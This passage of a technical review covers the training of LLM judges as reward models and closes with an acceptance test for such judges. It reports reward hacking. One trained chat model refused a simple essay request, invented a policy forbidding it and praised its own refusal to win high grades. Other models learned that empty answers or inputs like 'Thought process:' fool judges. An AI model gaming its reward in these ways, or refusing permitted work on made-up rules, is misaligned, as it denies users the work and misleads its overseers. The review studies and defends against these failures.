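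Most of this gain probably came from fewer false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right ones, and only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions. A language model can match 1/2 with 0.5, which a text comparison may treat as different.

The experiment shows that FARE is a useful answer checker. It doesn't test whether FARE could reward sound reasoning, because FARE compared only final answers. The experiment also ran for only 120 updates. In another study in the review, a fine-tuned judge's rewards diverged from the true results only after about 450 steps, so in a longer run a model might still have learned to get FARE to reward wrong answers.

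### When a stronger model defines the truth

When a task has no reference answer, researchers can treat a strong "gold" model's verdicts as correct. They train smaller judges on its labels, use those judges to supply rewards in training, and assess the results with the gold model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for general chat instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge.

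The gold judge graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The smaller judges were all Qwen3 models, and some learned by SFT to give a grade directly. The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning, while others skipped the imitation. Each judge then provided the rewards for training chat models for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

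| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct grade | 87.8 | Improved, then got much worse |
| 14B, direct grade with criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 8B, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | Kept improving |

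The 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but it worked less well as a training reward. Larger direct judges only delayed the decline. In every case, the chat models eventually received nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them.

The apparent success of the reasoning judges was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read over 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the model refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, added a marker for the end of its response and then praised its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently, and the gold judge still gave its answers high grades after the researchers rewrote the grading prompt to prevent this. The model also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public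 benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the smaller judges probably learned to miss the same errors, so the same answers fooled both. The final grades could not reveal this problem because they came from the gold judge, which had also supplied the labels and the reasoning to imitate.

### When more judge training makes a worse reward

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested judges on creative writing. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with those votes 79% of the time. The gold judge relabelled about 21,800 pairs of stories for training judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these were trained by SFT to give only a verdict, and others by reinforcement learning to reason first. The trained judges then chose the better story in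 each pair of new stories from another model, which was trained on their choices by DPO.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on the fixed test than the direct-verdict judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge preferred the best stories from the model trained with direct verdicts. The average lead was 126 Elo points, an expected win rate of about 67%. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

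One experiment compared versions of the same 4B reasoning judge from different points in its training. Its accuracy on a fixed test rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version worked better as a reward than the 300-step version. The last 50 steps may have taught the judge details of the test's stories that didn't carry over to newly written ones, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. Using a larger judge helped more consistently. When judges gave direct verdicts, a 4B writing model peaked at 1,488 Elo with a 4B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge.

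These ratings also depend on the gold judge. With a 4B writing model and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the top-rated direct-verdict model shared the same opening line. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the direct-verdict side in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the result.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict. The studies used different tasks and training methods, but in both the winning judges resembled the gold judge. In the chat study they had copied the gold judge's reasoning, and in the story study they gave direct verdicts, as the gold judge did. This resemblance might explain both results, in which case neither shows which kind of judge produces better text.

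Their evidence about judging mathematics is indirect, because an essay or story has no answer key to show whether the gold judge is right. But they do show that agreement on a fixed set can hide weaknesses that a model then learns to exploit during training. This also happens in mathematics. In one experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, a process reward model supplied the final reward, and accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

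The preference for direct verdicts is less likely to carry over, since FARE-20B lost 11 points on ProcessBench when it couldn't reason first. DeepSeek succeeded with its proof verifier, so collapse isn't inevitable.

### An acceptance test

A developer can run four tests, starting with the cheapest. Each can also help find a fault in the training data.

Developers should test the judge separately on problems, solvers and label sources held out from training. The first test uses new solutions to training problems, written by a solver from the training data and labelled by the training method. The developer then changes one of the three at a time.

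| What changes | What a drop in accuracy suggests about the training data |
|---|---|
| The problems | Too few problems, so that the judge memorised their answers |
| The solver | Mistakes or writing habits from too few models |
| The source of the labels | Mistakes by the labeller that the judge has learned |

For the last row, people or a different method should relabel the same solutions. A random split of the training data would miss all three faults.

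**2. Swapping the order of the answers** may change the judge's verdicts. If the inconsistent verdicts usually favour the first position, the better answer may have come first too often in training, or training may have failed to remove a bias in the starting model. If they favour both positions equally, the judge is probably guessing and needs training on more pairs of that kind with reliable labels.

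A developer can't swap the order of solutions for a judge that sees only one at a time, but can submit an empty answer, a single colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi report that inputs of this kind fooled a prompted Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. If they fool the trained judge, the flawed solutions in its training data were probably all serious attempts.

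**3. Experts can audit a sample.** They should grade separate samples of accepted and rejected solutions without seeing the verdicts. Accepted solutions that are wrong suggest that the labelling method misses errors. Rejected solutions that are right suggest that the labels were too strict or the training problems too easy.

If experts find no wrong solutions among 60 that the judge accepted, probably fewer than 5% of all the solutions it accepts are wrong. Grading 60 accepted and 60 rejected solutions costs $1,600 if each takes an expert 20 minutes at $40 an hour.

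Adding more judge models is a weak substitute for this audit. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Watching the reward isn't enough either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that one generally can't tell from the information available during training which accepted answers are wrong.

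The experts should also read some of the judge's critiques. A correct verdict supported by a false reason suggests that rejection sampling let lucky guesses into the training set. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), judges trained only on verdicts did not learn to judge reliably whether code was correct. Rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts improved their verdicts.

**4. The test should use the solver whose answers the judge will grade.** One judge in the review rejected 68% of a weaker solver's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger solver's. A similar drop in this test suggests that the training solutions came from models that were too weak or too old. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* measured this problem.

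If the judge will select solutions, its choices should beat both a single answer and a majority vote. If it will supply a reward, the developer should run a trial with several saved versions of the judge and measure the trained model with an answer key or expert grades. The trial has to be long enough for the model to discover tricks that fool the judge. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's grades began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the reward rises but the independent score doesn't, the wrong answers with the highest rewards show what the training data lacked. The developer can label these answers correctly and add them to the next version of the training set.
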